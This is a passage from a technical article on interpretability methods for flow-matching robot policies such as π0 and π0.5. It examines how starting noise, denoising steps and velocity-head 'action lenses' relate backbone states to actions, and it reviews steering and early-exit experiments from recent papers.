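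| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.57 | −1.00 | −1.57 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.57 | −1.00 | −1.57 |

The two runs end at the actions +1 and −1, but their backbone states are all identical, so no readout of the backbone could tell them apart. A probe trained with squared error to predict the action from the backbone would do best by predicting the average, 0, which leads straight into the obstacle.

The expert's velocities differ between the runs, but the first four have the wrong sign in each run. The estimate has the right sign from the second step on, though it is small at first and doesn't pass 0.5 until halfway through.

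Even a correct velocity does not always determine the action. At flow time 0.5 the formula becomes $2(\tanh 2x - x)$, which is zero at both $x=0.96$ and $x=-0.96$. Two runs that pass through these points at that time have the same velocity but finish on opposite sides of the obstacle, so telling them apart also requires the noisy value $x$.

The action also depends on the number of steps. Starting from +0.5, the same ideal velocity function gives an action of 0 with one step, 0.46 with two, and 1.00 with five or ten. The expert's states at flow time 0 are identical in all these runs.

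The largest term in the sum isn't necessarily the one that determined which action the policy produced. In the run from +0.5, the finished action of 1 is exactly the sum of 0.5 from the noise, −0.15 from the first four steps and 0.65 from the last six. Although the last six steps contributed the most, the sign of the starting noise determined which side the action would end up on, and those steps moved it there.

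### When the noise only adds an offset

All this depends on two separate groups of good actions. Suppose instead that the demonstrators' actions for an observation $o$ follow a single Gaussian with mean $\mu(o)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The ideal velocity is then linear in the noisy value, apart from a constant:

$$v^*(x,\tau,o) = \mu + \frac{\tau\sigma^2-(1-\tau)}{\tau^2\sigma^2+(1-\tau)^2}\,(x-\tau\mu)$$

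Following this velocity exactly from $x_0=\epsilon$ gives

$$x_\tau = \tau\mu + \epsilon\sqrt{\tau^2\sigma^2+(1-\tau)^2}, \qquad a = \mu(o) + \sigma\epsilon$$

So the noise only adds an offset to the mean. If the demonstrators reach for 0.6 with a spread of 0.1, noise values of +0.5 and −0.5 lead to 0.65 and 0.55. If the object moves and they reach for 0.2 instead, the same noise values lead to 0.25 and 0.15. Ten Euler steps are coarse enough to shrink the offset, giving 0.63 and 0.57 in the first case, but the action is still the mean plus a multiple of the noise. For several joints, a matrix replaces $\sigma$.

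Here a backbone state leads to a particular action, $\mu(o)$. Flow matching doesn't rule out a linear map from some backbone layer to $\mu(o)$, so one may exist. But the model doesn't contain such a map as a weight matrix, because it computes $\mu(o)$ with all the expert's layers.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, prove a related bound for strongly log-concave distributions, a wider class of single-peaked distributions. If a small change in the observation changes the ideal velocity by at most $L$ times as much, then for fixed noise it changes the finished action by at most $L\sqrt{1+1/\kappa}$ times as much. The number $\kappa$ measures how concentrated the distribution is, and for a Gaussian $1/\kappa$ is the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.1, $\sqrt{1+1/\kappa}$ is about 1.005, so even infinitely many steps make the action hardly more sensitive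 to the observation than a single velocity is.

The theorem concerns ideal velocities, but measurements on trained policies agree with it. Pan and colleagues nudged the robot into nearby positions and recorded how much the policies' actions changed. On all three tasks, the actions of flow policies changed less than those of regression policies, which predict the action directly. On Tool-Hang, a task with a precise insertion, the figures were 1.41 for flow and 1.71 for regression with the robot's state as input. So when good actions form a single cluster, the path from observation to action is complicated because of the layers inside the network, which a language model also has, rather than because of the denoising loop.

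### Heads that drop the noise or the steps

Some policies avoid part of the problem by using a regression head, which outputs the action in one pass without any noise. In OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 variant of OpenVLA, the head is a small multi-layer network that takes the backbone's final states and outputs a chunk of continuous actions. It is trained on the absolute error. The last layer of such a head maps a state to an action, but backbone states still go through the head's nonlinear layers first.

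Pan and colleagues made regression policies out of denoising networks by setting both the noise and the flow time to zero. With zero noise, the velocity target $a-\epsilon$ is simply $a$. A π0 trained this way should therefore have a last linear layer that outputs the action itself, which is an unembedding for actions in nearly the full sense. They fine-tuned π0 on the LIBERO benchmark with several training objectives, and the success rates (in %) suggest that the change costs little:

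| Objective | Object | Goal | Spatial | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching, ten steps | 97.4 | 95.0 | 95.8 | 81.6 |
| Regression, squared error | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.2 | 78.0 |
| Regression, absolute error | 95.2 | 88.0 | 95.8 | 62.4 |
| Minimal iterative policy | 95.8 | 95.2 | 97.6 | 82.2 |

The minimal iterative policy in the bottom row is their own design. At run time it makes two passes without noise. The network first predicts the action from zero, then receives 0.9 times that prediction and predicts the action again. Training adds noise only to the input of the second pass. Both passes are trained to predict the action, so a lens on either would also target an action rather than a velocity. On these four suites, the policy did about as well as flow matching.

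When the good actions form two separate groups, squared-error regression has the problem described above, and in the obstacle example it outputs 0. Regression makes the output readable, but only by assuming that one action per observation is enough.

One-step heads keep the noise and drop the repeated steps. A single Euler step won't do, since it gives 0 in the obstacle example whatever the noise. MeanFlow instead trains the network to predict the average velocity over the whole path. From +0.5 the ideal velocity at the start is −0.5, but the average velocity is +0.5, because the path ends at 1. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) use it in *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*. With $u$ for the average velocity between flow time $\tau$ and a later time $\sigma$, the network has to satisfy

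$$u = v + (\sigma-\tau)\,\frac{du}{d\tau}$$

where the derivative follows the path. This lets training proceed without ever integrating the path. When the two times coincide, the equation reduces to ordinary flow matching, and training includes many such cases to keep the network anchored.

At run time the policy computes $a = \epsilon + u$ in one pass. Sun and colleagues' head ends in a layer normalisation and a linear layer, so

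$$a = \epsilon + W\,\mathrm{norm}(h) + c$$

where $h$ is the last state. The average over ten states has become a single state, and the last linear layer gives the action once one adds the noise. Eight transformer blocks still come before it. The backbone-to-action map is still missing too, because the vision and language encoders run without the noise. The design works reasonably well. On 18 simulated kitchen tasks it succeeded in 55.6% of trials, against 54.6% for π0.5 and 56.9% for GR00T N1.7, and one pass of the whole policy took 6.1 milliseconds. Sun and colleagues trained each policy only once, so these differences don't establish a ranking.

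Consistency policies are a related method that learns to jump from a noisy chunk to the end of its path, usually by imitating a trained denoising model. In the obstacle example, such a model would jump from +0.5 straight to 1, where the ordinary estimate is 0. These jumps can reduce accuracy. Pan and colleagues tested a two-step consistency trajectory model in three difficult task settings. Its average success rates were 32%, 58% and 26%, compared with 40%, 73% and 70% for the flow policy.

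A flow can also start from the robot's recent actions instead of noise, as in A2A, a method that *MARS Policy* (2026) adapts. Two runs with the same observation and history then give the same action, so the argument from noise no longer applies, but the arguments from the flow's steps and nonlinear layers still do.

### How much the noise matters in trained policies

We need experiments to tell whether a given policy behaves more like the obstacle example or the Gaussian. Black and colleagues say they used flow matching in π0 partly because it can model action distributions with several separate peaks, but trained policies may not use this ability.

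Pan and colleagues looked for evidence that the noise chooses between incompatible actions and mostly didn't find it. They compared flow and regression policies with the same network architectures on 28 benchmarks. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mainly those that need high precision. They also ran a flow policy with zero noise, with random noise, and with the average of 64 actions generated from different noise samples. If the noise often chose between incompatible actions, the averaged action should fail badly, just as averaging two paths around an obstacle can steer a robot into it.

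| Success rate (%) | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero noise | 97 | 99 | 78 |
| Random noise | 97 | 99 | 80 |
| Average of 64 actions | 95 | 97 | 76 |

In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. Pan and colleagues picked a moment when going round the left or the right side was equally good, and all the samples went to the same side. They attribute this to demonstrations being sparse compared with the variety of possible observations. The training data rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same image, so a policy can learn to switch sides based on small details of the image. In the kitchen task, deterministic policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the random ones, so most of that variety must have come from the observations.

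*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports a similar collapse and traces it to the learned network. Eight of its ten policies produced only one of two kinds of action in all 50 evaluation rollouts. When the same sampler used a denoiser computed analytically from the demonstrations, 256 starting noises led to actions near 174 different expert chunks, spread over both kinds. The paper attributes the collapse to training that pairs each action with random noise, so the network gets no consistent association between the two and its response to the noise becomes flat. A real network may therefore respond less to the noise than the ideal velocity in the obstacle example does.

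Steering experiments suggest the opposite. Wagenmaker and colleagues freeze a policy and use reinforcement learning to train a small network that chooses the starting noise for each situation. In simulation, this raised π0's success on one pick-and-place task from about 20% to about 100%. On a real arm, π0 turned on a toaster in 5 of 20 trials before steering and 18 of 20 after, and its successes at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 to 19. The noise must have changed the actions, because the method changes nothing else. But the small network can choose noise that random sampling would almost never produce, and Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that the policy's actions need not match the demonstrations in that case.

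Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, run a test closer to normal use. They draw noise vectors at random or search for good ones, then use a single vector for every chunk of every episode, whatever the observation. In 46 of 51 tasks, the best vector beat fresh random noise on starting positions that the search hadn't used. For a simulated cube-picking policy, the success rate rose from 38.5% to 96%. They also tried six vectors on a real robot that picks up a block. The success rate was 80% with fresh noise and 98% with the best fixed vector, while another vector succeeded only 2 times in 50.

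In one of their tasks, which is similar to the two-action example, a simulated robot has to reach a finish line without hitting any of several obstacles. With 300 different fixed vectors, the same policy took many routes between the obstacles, including one that the demonstrations don't support.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues mostly compared success rates, which can be the same even when a policy acts differently. They also drew fresh noise for each chunk, so any offsets would tend to cancel over an episode, whereas a fixed noise vector repeats the same offset. If a policy tends to close the gripper slightly too high, a vector that always shifts it down by a few millimetres could turn many failures into successes, and one that always shifts it up could ruin nearly every attempt. Even a purely Gaussian policy could behave like this. So the steering results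 show that noise affects success, but only some of them, such as the obstacle course, show that it determines which of several distinct actions the policy takes.

How strongly the action depends on the noise also varies. Wagenmaker and colleagues expect many noise samples to give nearly the same action when the demonstrators acted alike, and their learning method uses this. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026) applies the method, and uses the same property, for robots moving among people. Patil and colleagues stress that neighbouring noise vectors can lead to substantially different actions. Both happen in the obstacle example, where all positive noise leads to 1 but a tiny step across zero changes the action to −1.

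Before reading a policy's backbone, researchers can check how much the actions depend on the noise. They can keep the observation fixed, run the expert on a few dozen noise samples, and see how far the finished actions spread and whether they form separate clusters. When comparing two instructions, they should start both runs from the same noise, as Jiang and colleagues do, because otherwise part of the difference may come from the noise.

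### The Jacobian: a linear map for one observation and one noise sample

Where no fixed linear map exists, one can still ask how a small change in an internal state would change the action. Take a state $h$, and let $a(h)$ be the finished chunk when the rest of the computation runs as usual. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives

$$J_{mn} = \frac{\partial a_m}{\partial h_n}, \qquad a(h+\Delta) \approx a(h) + J\Delta$$

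with $\Delta$ a small change to the state. For a single backbone token in π0, $J$ has 1,600 rows, one for each number in the chunk, and 2,048 columns. It is a linear map from a state to an action, but it is valid only near that state, for one observation and one noise sample.

A backbone state affects every denoising step, so its effects accumulate. Writing $J_i$ for the derivative of the noisy chunk $x_i$ with respect to $h$, we have $J_0 = 0$, because the noise doesn't depend on the backbone, and then

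$$J_{i+1} = J_i + \delta\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial x}J_i + \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial h}\right)$$

The last term is the state's direct effect on the velocity at that step. The term before it carries forward the effects of earlier steps, because changing the chunk changes the velocity. After ten steps, $J_{10}$ is the Jacobian of the action.

The range of noise over which one linear map holds depends on the policy. In the Gaussian case, the derivative of the action with respect to the noise is $\sigma$ everywhere, so the Jacobian is the same for all noise values. In the obstacle example with ten steps, the derivative is about 4,500 at a noise value of 0 and practically zero at 0.5.

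A state can affect the action even when the action's derivative with respect to that state is zero. Suppose the backbone state contains a number $b$ that encodes a preference between the two sides, and the expert's estimate becomes $\tanh(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2 + b)$. With $b=0$ the sides are equally good, and with $b=-1$ the left is the correct side 88% of the time. Starting from a noise value of +0.5, the robot passes on the right when $b=0$ and on the left when $b=-1$. Yet the Jacobian at $b=0$ is practically zero, so a linear approximation there would predict almost no effect from changing $b$.

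Averaging the derivative over many noise samples would again give a single fixed matrix, as the Jacobian lens does for language models by averaging over texts. In the obstacle example, the average derivative with respect to the noise is about 0.8. For a noise value of 0.5, the averaged map predicts an action of 0.4, but the robot's action is 1. The average would also be hard to estimate, because 90% of it comes from fewer than one in 3,000 noise samples. It would be easier to estimate for a trained network with a flatter response to noise, but the averaged map could still predict an action that the robot never takes.

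## Reading the action expert through its own velocity head

The velocity head turns the action expert's last state into a velocity, although no fixed matrix turns a single state into an action. We can also apply the head to an earlier state, such as the one after layer 5 or layer 10, as the logit lens does with the unembedding. Jiang and colleagues did this with four robot policies, calling the method a layerwise action lens, to see whether a changed instruction already affects the predicted motion partway through the network.

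### How the action lens works

The experiment uses LIBERO-Object, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to put a named grocery item into a basket. Jiang and colleagues let each policy complete one task with the normal instruction and recorded its inputs every time it planned a new chunk. They then regenerated each chunk from the recorded inputs, once with the original instruction and once with each altered one. The robot never executes these new chunks, so the images, the robot's state and any stored history are the same for every instruction. They also kept the denoising schedule and the starting noise the same.

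During each rerun, the lens reads the action tokens after every layer of every denoising step. Let $h_i^\ell$ be one token's state after layer $\ell$ of step $i$. In π0.5 the reading is

$$\hat v_i^{\,\ell} = W\,\mathrm{AdaNorm}(h_i^\ell,\tau_i) + c$$

where $W$ and $c$ are the velocity head's weights and bias, and AdaNorm is the model's own final normalisation with the scale and shift for that step's flow time. The lens then adds this velocity to the current noisy chunk, multiplied by the usual step size:

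$$\hat x_{i+1}^{\,\ell} = x_i + \delta\,\hat v_i^{\,\ell}$$

The result is the noisy chunk that would come next if the model skipped its remaining layers for this one step. At the last layer, it equals the chunk the model computes. Anyone who writes their own version can test it by checking for this match, because a wrong sign, normalisation or flow time would break it.

Finally, the lens compares an altered instruction $q$ with the original one at the same layer and step:

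$$D_q^{\,i,\ell} = \frac{1}{HC}\,\big\lVert \hat x_{i+1}^{\,\ell}(q) - \hat x_{i+1}^{\,\ell}(\mathrm{orig})\big\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk and $C=7$ is the number of action coordinates in LIBERO, which cover translation, rotation and the gripper. Jiang and colleagues average this distance over all recorded moments. They leave it in each model's normalised units, so distances aren't comparable across policies.

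| Policy | Steps | Layers | Actions × coordinates | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 | 18 | 10 × 7 | Adaptive normalisation, then the velocity head |
| GR00T N1.7 | 4 | 32 | 16 × 7 | Normalisation adjusted for flow time, output projection, then a mapping for LIBERO's robot |
| FastWAM | 10 | 30 | 32 × 7 | The trained action head |
| LingBot-VA | 10 | 30 | 16 × 7 | Normalisation adjusted for flow time, then the output projection |

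(In LingBot-VA's first chunk, the context fixes four of the actions, so the comparison covers the other 12.)

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. As *HINT-WAM* (Phuong, Li and Wang, 2026) describes it, FastWAM closely resembles π0 but uses a video model as its backbone, so the lens carries over easily.

### Which instructions moved the readings

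Overall, a random sentence changed the readings most in all four policies, followed by naming another object in the scene, then naming something absent from the scene. The gaps between the three generally widened at later denoising steps, though the pattern varied between layers and models.

So the instruction does influence the expert's intermediate predictions, even though the same policies mostly still went for the original object when the instruction named a different one. But the evidence comes from one successful rollout per model, with each altered instruction fixed throughout, and the ordering might depend on the particular words.

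The random sentence is also hard to compare with the others because it replaces the verb and destination as well as the noun. Its large effect may only mean that more of the input changed. Jiang and colleagues also built such sentences from templates and word lists without checking whether they made sense. The two noun conditions are more alike, but they differ in familiarity as well as visibility. Every object in these scenes also appears in the policy's training tasks, whereas the absent nouns come from a general list that includes "volcano" and "umbrella". LIBERO-Object has ten grocery items and each scene contains six, so naming one of the other four would show whether visibility or familiarity matters.

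The distance $D$ also has no direction. Suppose the original object is on the left, the newly named one is on the right, and the original reading for sideways motion is −0.6. If the new instruction changes the reading to −0.4, the squared distance is 0.04. If a random sentence changes it to −1.0, the squared distance is 0.16, but the arm would move further away from the new object. To detect movement towards the named object, one would have to project the change onto the object's direction, which a simulator can supply. In this example the projections are +0.2 and −0.4.

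### Next noisy chunk or finished action

Jiang and colleagues read out the next noisy chunk. This stays close to what the model does, but it affects how we should interpret the growth at later steps. Their difference between two instructions has two parts:

$$\big[x_i(q)-x_i(\mathrm{orig})\big] + \delta\big[\hat v_i^{\,\ell}(q)-\hat v_i^{\,\ell}(\mathrm{orig})\big]$$

Only the second bracket depends on the layer. The first is the difference between the two runs' chunks that has accumulated over earlier denoising steps. It is zero at the first step because both runs start from the same noise.

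The alternative is to extrapolate to the finished action, using the estimate $x_i + (1-\tau_i)\hat v_i^{\,\ell}$ from the obstacle example. Phuong and colleagues call this estimate the implied action. It assumes that the velocity read at this step stays constant until the end.

Suppose two instructions call for actions of 0.6 and 0.2 in one coordinate, and both runs start from the same noise value, −1.4. The ideal velocities are then constant at 2.0 and 1.6. The table compares the last layer with a layer whose reading gives the same velocity in both runs, regardless of the instruction.

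| Squared distance | Step 0 | Step 5 | Step 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next chunk, last layer | 0.0016 | 0.058 | 0.16 |
| Next chunk, blind layer | 0 | 0.040 | 0.13 |
| Finished action, last layer | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Finished action, blind layer | 0 | 0.040 | 0.13 |

The last layer predicts 0.6 and 0.2 from the start, yet the distance between the next chunks grows a hundredfold. With GR00T's four steps, it would grow sixteenfold. FastWAM could show an even larger increase, because Phuong and colleagues use a schedule for it with the largest steps near the end. The method would produce some widening even if language's effect on the velocity never changed, so the widening gaps that Jiang and colleagues report don't show that the expert becomes more sensitive to language as denoising proceeds.

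Extrapolation removes this growth for the last layer but not for a layer that ignores the instruction. By step 9, such a layer has a distance of 0.13 with or without extrapolation, almost as large as the last layer's. The most reliable comparison between layers is therefore at step 0, where the chunks are identical. At later steps, one can compare the velocities alone, or put the original run's noisy chunk into both runs before each step. The second option is better because the expert also receives the chunk as input, so when the chunks differ, the velocities can differ too, even if the instruction has no effect at that step.

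Neither quantity is an action that the robot would perform. *StreamingVLA* (2026), a method that lets a robot start moving before a whole chunk is ready, describes the intermediate chunks of π0.5 as neither complete nor accurate. Phuong and colleagues point out that the implied action equals the policy's output only at the last step. The implied action is still easier to interpret for questions about the whole motion, since it is at least an estimate of that motion. The next chunk suits questions about what one denoising step does.

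### One noise sample or many

Using the same noise in two runs isolates the effect of the instruction, but only along the path that starts from that noise. In the two-action example, a small push can switch the action to the other side for one starting value but not for another. A researcher who looks at a single sample could conclude that the instruction has no effect or that it completely changes the action, depending on the starting value.

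Repeating the comparison with a few dozen noise samples solves this, as long as one doesn't average the actions first. Suppose one instruction always leads to the action 0, and another leads to −1 for half the samples and +1 for the other half. The average is 0 in both cases, but the energy distance, which compares whole sets of samples, detects the change. It equals twice the average distance between actions from different sets, minus the average distance within each set, which here gives 2 − 0 − 1 = 1.

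Phuong and colleagues use a closely related quantity, the energy score, to train FastWAM's action expert. Their teacher is a copy of the policy that also receives the future video of the demonstration. The policy being trained doesn't see this video, so several different teacher actions can seem possible given its inputs. Matching the teacher's velocity would teach it only the average of those actions. Phuong and colleagues therefore run several noise samples through the policy, pull the implied actions towards a sample from the teacher, and push them apart from each other. The same reasoning applies to reading the policy without training it.

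Using many noise samples also gives a scale for judging the distances. If changing the noise under a fixed instruction produces a larger distance than changing the instruction under fixed noise, the instruction's effect is small compared with the policy's ordinary variation across noise samples, however clear the curve looks.

### The raw head or a trained correction

The action lens uses the velocity head unchanged, so like the logit lens, it depends on the layers sharing a basis. No one seems to have published an equivalent of the tuned lens for an action expert, with a separate map for each layer and denoising step.

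Izzo and colleagues came closest, although their aim was to make policies faster. They attached an extra transformer block to the action expert at each of several depths (in π0.5, after layers 6, 9, 12, 14 and 16 of 18). Each block starts as a copy of the layer at that depth and passes its output to the original, frozen head. The same block is used at every denoising step. They compared these exits with layer truncation, which applies the head directly to the intermediate state, as the action lens does. The trained exits worked better throughout the action expert, by up to 86% in success rate, with the largest gains at the shallower exits.

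This is strong evidence that the raw head decodes the earlier layers incorrectly, but it probably overstates the error of a single reading. A truncated policy updates the action chunk with each wrong velocity and continues from the result, whereas the action lens updates the chunk with the full model's velocities and takes its readings without feeding them back.

The trained exits also show how much the last layers contribute. With an exit after layer 14, π0.5's success on a simulated pick-and-place task fell from 67% to 7%. Izzo and colleagues found that closing a door or a drawer still worked even with shallow exits, and they attribute the difference to precision. An intermediate reading may therefore have the right general direction well before it is accurate enough for a grasp.

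However, these exits have two drawbacks as lenses. First, a whole transformer block can compute new things as well as translate between bases, so a good reading doesn't prove that the information was already available in a usable form. Second, the training loss gives weight 1 to the error against the demonstrated action and only 0.5 to the error against the full model's velocity. An exit can thus learn to predict the demonstrations better than the policy does, which would make it a poor description of that policy.

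An action version of the tuned lens could avoid both drawbacks by fitting an affine map from each intermediate state to the model's own final velocity for the same chunk, flow time and observation. For π0.5, a separate square correction matrix for each of 17 layers and ten steps would need about 178 million parameters. But the head has only 32 rows, so apart from the normalisation, a correction followed by the head is equivalent to a single 32-row matrix, and fitting that directly takes about 5.6 million parameters. The lens is then hardly different from a linear probe trained to predict the model's own velocity. An unembedding with hundreds of thousands of rows constrains a tuned lens far more than this head does.

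### A formula that is exact only at the head

Izzo and colleagues replaced the remaining layers. Another experiment kept them and tested whether the head's matrix predicts the effect of changing a state. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FAVR*, add features from a video model to a frozen policy to improve its actions. At each denoising step they compute a feature vector $x$ (not the noisy chunk here) and a gate $g$, which admits between 0 and 100% of each entry. If they add the result to the final normalised state $h$, the velocity becomes

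$$W(h + g\odot x) + c = v + W\,\mathrm{diag}(x)\,g$$

where $v$ is the velocity without the addition. A small network estimates how far the frozen policy's velocity is from the correct one, and an optimiser chooses the gate that comes closest to filling the gap.

If the head has a single row (1, 1) and the feature vector is (0.5, −0.2), fully opening the gate for the first entry adds 0.5 to the velocity, and fully opening it for the second subtracts 0.2. A gate of (1, 1) therefore adds 0.3, which exactly corrects a velocity that is 0.3 too low. The calculation is right for any state because nothing comes after the head.

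At an earlier layer, the same addition passes through attention, feed-forward blocks and normalisation before it reaches the head. The 0.5 could become 0.1 or change sign. Wu and colleagues tested this with LingBot-VLA (a different model from LingBot-VA) on five simulated two-armed tasks, with 50 trials per task. They chose the gate either with the head's formula, as before, or with a network trained to choose it.

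| Where the features enter | Gate from the head's formula | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12 | 67.2% | 75.2% |
| Layer 24 | 66.8% | 79.6% |
| Layer 36 | 65.6% | 74.4% |
| Just before the head | 82.0% | 69.6% |

The frozen policy succeeded in 68.8% of trials. The 69.6% comes from a separate comparison of gating methods, apparently with the features in the final position. With 250 trials, the standard error of each result is about three percentage points, so the formula's small losses at the earlier layers could be chance. The formula clearly brought no improvement there, but it raised success by 13 points at the head. The learned gates did better at all three earlier layers because they could adapt to what the later layers do.

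Wu and colleagues write to the states rather than read them, and success rates measure error only indirectly. Still, at layer 12, their formula and the action lens both assume that one can ignore everything between that layer and the head. Even the results at layer 36, the deepest they tried, don't suggest that this assumption becomes safe near the end.

The right correction also depends on the denoising step. When Wu and colleagues computed the gate at the first step and reused it for the other nine, the success rate fell from 82.0% to 72.0%. On the task of moving a can next to a pot, it fell from 86% to 66%. A lens correction fitted at one flow time may also fail at another, and fitting one map to all ten steps pooled together could hide this.

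### How to recognise a bad reading

When the logit lens fails on a language model, the output often looks like nonsense. Failures of the action lens are harder to notice, because almost any seven numbers describe a possible motion. The normalisation makes this worse by bringing every state to a standard size, so even a layer that has computed very little can yield a velocity of normal magnitude. Comparing the readings under two instructions cancels any constant error, but not an error in scale or direction.

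In the early layers, the reading may mostly reflect the noisy action, because attention has brought in little of the scene so far. The head needs access to the noisy action because the ideal velocity contains the term $-x/(1-\tau)$. If an early layer gave only this term, the implied action would be zero, which looks reasonable in normalised coordinates. One can detect this problem by changing the noise and the scene separately. If the velocity changes with the noise but not with the scene, the reading contains little information about the task.

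The padded coordinates in π0.5 offer another check, because their correct velocity is $-x/(1-\tau)$ whatever the scene. If a layer's reading gets even these coordinates wrong, the head probably can't read that layer properly. Getting them right doesn't guarantee that the motor readings are right, since those use other rows of the head.

Earlier layers may hold the information in a different basis. There is less reason to expect all layers to share a basis here than in PaliGemma, which uses the same table of vectors for its input embedding and unembedding. *MolmoAct2* (2026), another flow-matching policy, uses separate projections for the noisy action and the velocity, and initialises the second so that the first velocity predictions are close to zero. When the basis differs, the readings typically stay far from the final velocity for many layers and then suddenly approach it. If a fitted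 linear map removes most of the error on new observations, the error was largely due to the basis. If only a nonlinear network can remove it, the later layers are probably still computing something that the velocity depends on.

Finally, even a perfect lens can show an average of several actions at early denoising steps, as in the two-action example, and this happens at the last layer too. It helps to plot the last layer's implied action against the finished chunk at every step, to see what the remaining denoising steps will change. Comparing an intermediate layer's implied action with the last layer's at the same step shows what the skipped layers would have changed.

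### Splitting the final velocity instead

One can also avoid reading intermediate states altogether and ask how much each layer adds to the final velocity. In π0.5 the last state is the token's embedding $h^0$ plus the gated outputs $u_j$ of 36 blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block in each layer. With $r$ for the root mean square of that last state, the velocity is

$$v = \frac{1}{r}\,W\,\mathrm{diag}\big(1+s(\tau)\big)\Big(h^0+\sum_{j=1}^{36}u_j\Big) + W\,b(\tau) + c$$

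where $s$ and $b$ are the scale and shift of the final normalisation. Once $r$ is known, this sum is exact and needs no assumption about earlier layers sharing a basis with the last one. It only counts direct contributions, however. If block 5 writes something that block 30 turns into motion, the credit goes to block 30.

A large contribution can also matter little for the robot's success. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each action token in a π0.5 model adds to the output of the attention blocks, after the gates. The first and last tokens of the 50-token chunk contributed about 1.5 times the average. Yet hiding both tokens from attention in every layer, or zeroing the values that other tokens read from them, changed the success rate over 250 episodes by less than four percentage points.

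### Controls for comparing expert states

Zheng and colleagues gave every altered run and its baseline the same observation and starting noise, and compared the finished chunks as well as the success rates. An action-lens study should do the same. Comparing the finished chunks matters because a change that shows up at layer 8 has no effect on the robot if it leaves the finished chunk the same.

They also found that identical runs can give different results. Graphics cards can add up the terms of an attention sum in varying order, which causes tiny rounding differences that can grow over an episode. In 7 to 11% of episodes, one execution of a policy succeeded and another execution of the same policy failed. The effect on one chunk should be much smaller, but it is easy to measure by running the original instruction twice and computing $D$ between the runs. Any difference between instructions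 should be well above this baseline.

Another of their controls replaces information instead of removing it. They replaced the values of selected action tokens with values from a different observation of the same task, rescaled to the original length so that only the direction changed. Doing this to two tokens near the start of the chunk, whose actions the robot carries out, lowered success by 28.4 points. Doing it to the first and last tokens lowered success by between 3.2 and 7.2 points, depending on which observation supplied the values. The comparison isn't quite even, because the robot executes only the first five actions of each chunk and so never reaches the last token. Any distance averaged over a whole chunk has the same problem, since it may include actions the robot never performs.

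In their routing experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced the attention between action tokens with a fixed pattern that depends only on how far apart two tokens are in the chunk. On three tasks, the policy succeeded in 42.7% of episodes with this pattern, compared with 38.7% when unmodified. With uniform attention or a shuffled version of the pattern, success fell to 3–4%. The action tokens evidently need to exchange information in an orderly way. But the action lens passes each token through the head separately, so a reading at layer 8 leaves out all the exchange in layers 9 to 18.

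## Reading the vision-language backbone: leftover vocabulary heads and rerunning the action expert

The action lens covers the action expert, but most of what the expert receives about the images and the instruction comes from the backbone. The velocity head can't read π0's backbone states because they are 2,048 numbers wide and the head takes 1,024. The backbone has its own head, the unembedding left over from its training as a language model, which produces words and, in some policies, action tokens. Another option is to stop the backbone early, run the whole action expert on what it has computed so far, and examine the resulting motion.

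### Words in the feed-forward weights

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the unembedding to a model's weights rather than its states. Every transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Only the activations $f_i(x)$ depend on the input. The value vectors $w_i$ are rows of a weight matrix and have the same dimension as the residual stream, so $W_U w_i$ gives one score per token. If the top tokens are "slow", "slowly" and "SLOW", the block should push the prediction towards those words whenever $f_i(x)$ is large. Like the logit lens, this method assumes that the layers share a basis with the last one. It needs no robot data, which is scarce.

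Häon and colleagues did this for OpenVLA and π0-FAST. They compared π0-FAST with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it started from, by drawing ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern. The two models had similar shares of meaningful vectors, even though π0-FAST was trained to output only actions. They estimate that robot training repurposed fewer than 25% of the feed-forward neurons for predicting actions.

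This measures how much of the language model survived, which is different from how much of it the policy uses. One vector in the last layer of the robot policy maps to given names such as "javier", "jorge" and "alberto", which presumably have no bearing on how to move an arm. Training is unlikely to change a vector that rarely activates on robot data, so the vector can still map to related words without affecting the robot's actions.

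Action tokens also made up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens for vectors in every layer, and were most common in the last. That is several times what chance would give, since they are only about 0.8% of either model's vocabulary. For one OpenVLA vector, the top token is the word "up" and the second is an action bin with the value 0.428. Häon and colleagues conclude that these models work on their control predictions from the earliest layers onwards. That may be right, but some of the effect could come from training a model to output only actions. Such training favors high scores for action tokens in every context, which could shift their rows in the unembedding so that they score fairly well against many unrelated vectors.

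### Steering a robot with value vectors

Changing the activations and watching the robot is a better test of whether the policy uses these words. Häon and colleagues picked groups of value vectors with a common theme and held their activations at a fixed number.

In simulation, they steered OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long, with ten rollouts per task and setting. Steering with the "fast" clusters moved the gripper 27.73% further on average than steering with the "slow" clusters, and up to 148.54% further in some settings. The reported effect sizes run from −0.09 to 1.42, so the effect was close to zero in at least one setting. Because the comparison is between two interventions, we also can't tell whether the fast clusters sped the arm up or the slow ones slowed it down.

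The real-robot trials included the missing baselines. A UR5 arm had two tasks, putting a toy penguin in a basket and putting a toy seal on a plate. Häon and colleagues fine-tuned a separate π0-FAST model for each task, using 75 penguin demonstrations at three lifting heights and 120 seal demonstrations at three speeds. The prompts never mentioned height or speed. They raised the activations of six hand-picked vectors and compared the results with those from not intervening, using six random vectors, and adding words to the prompt.

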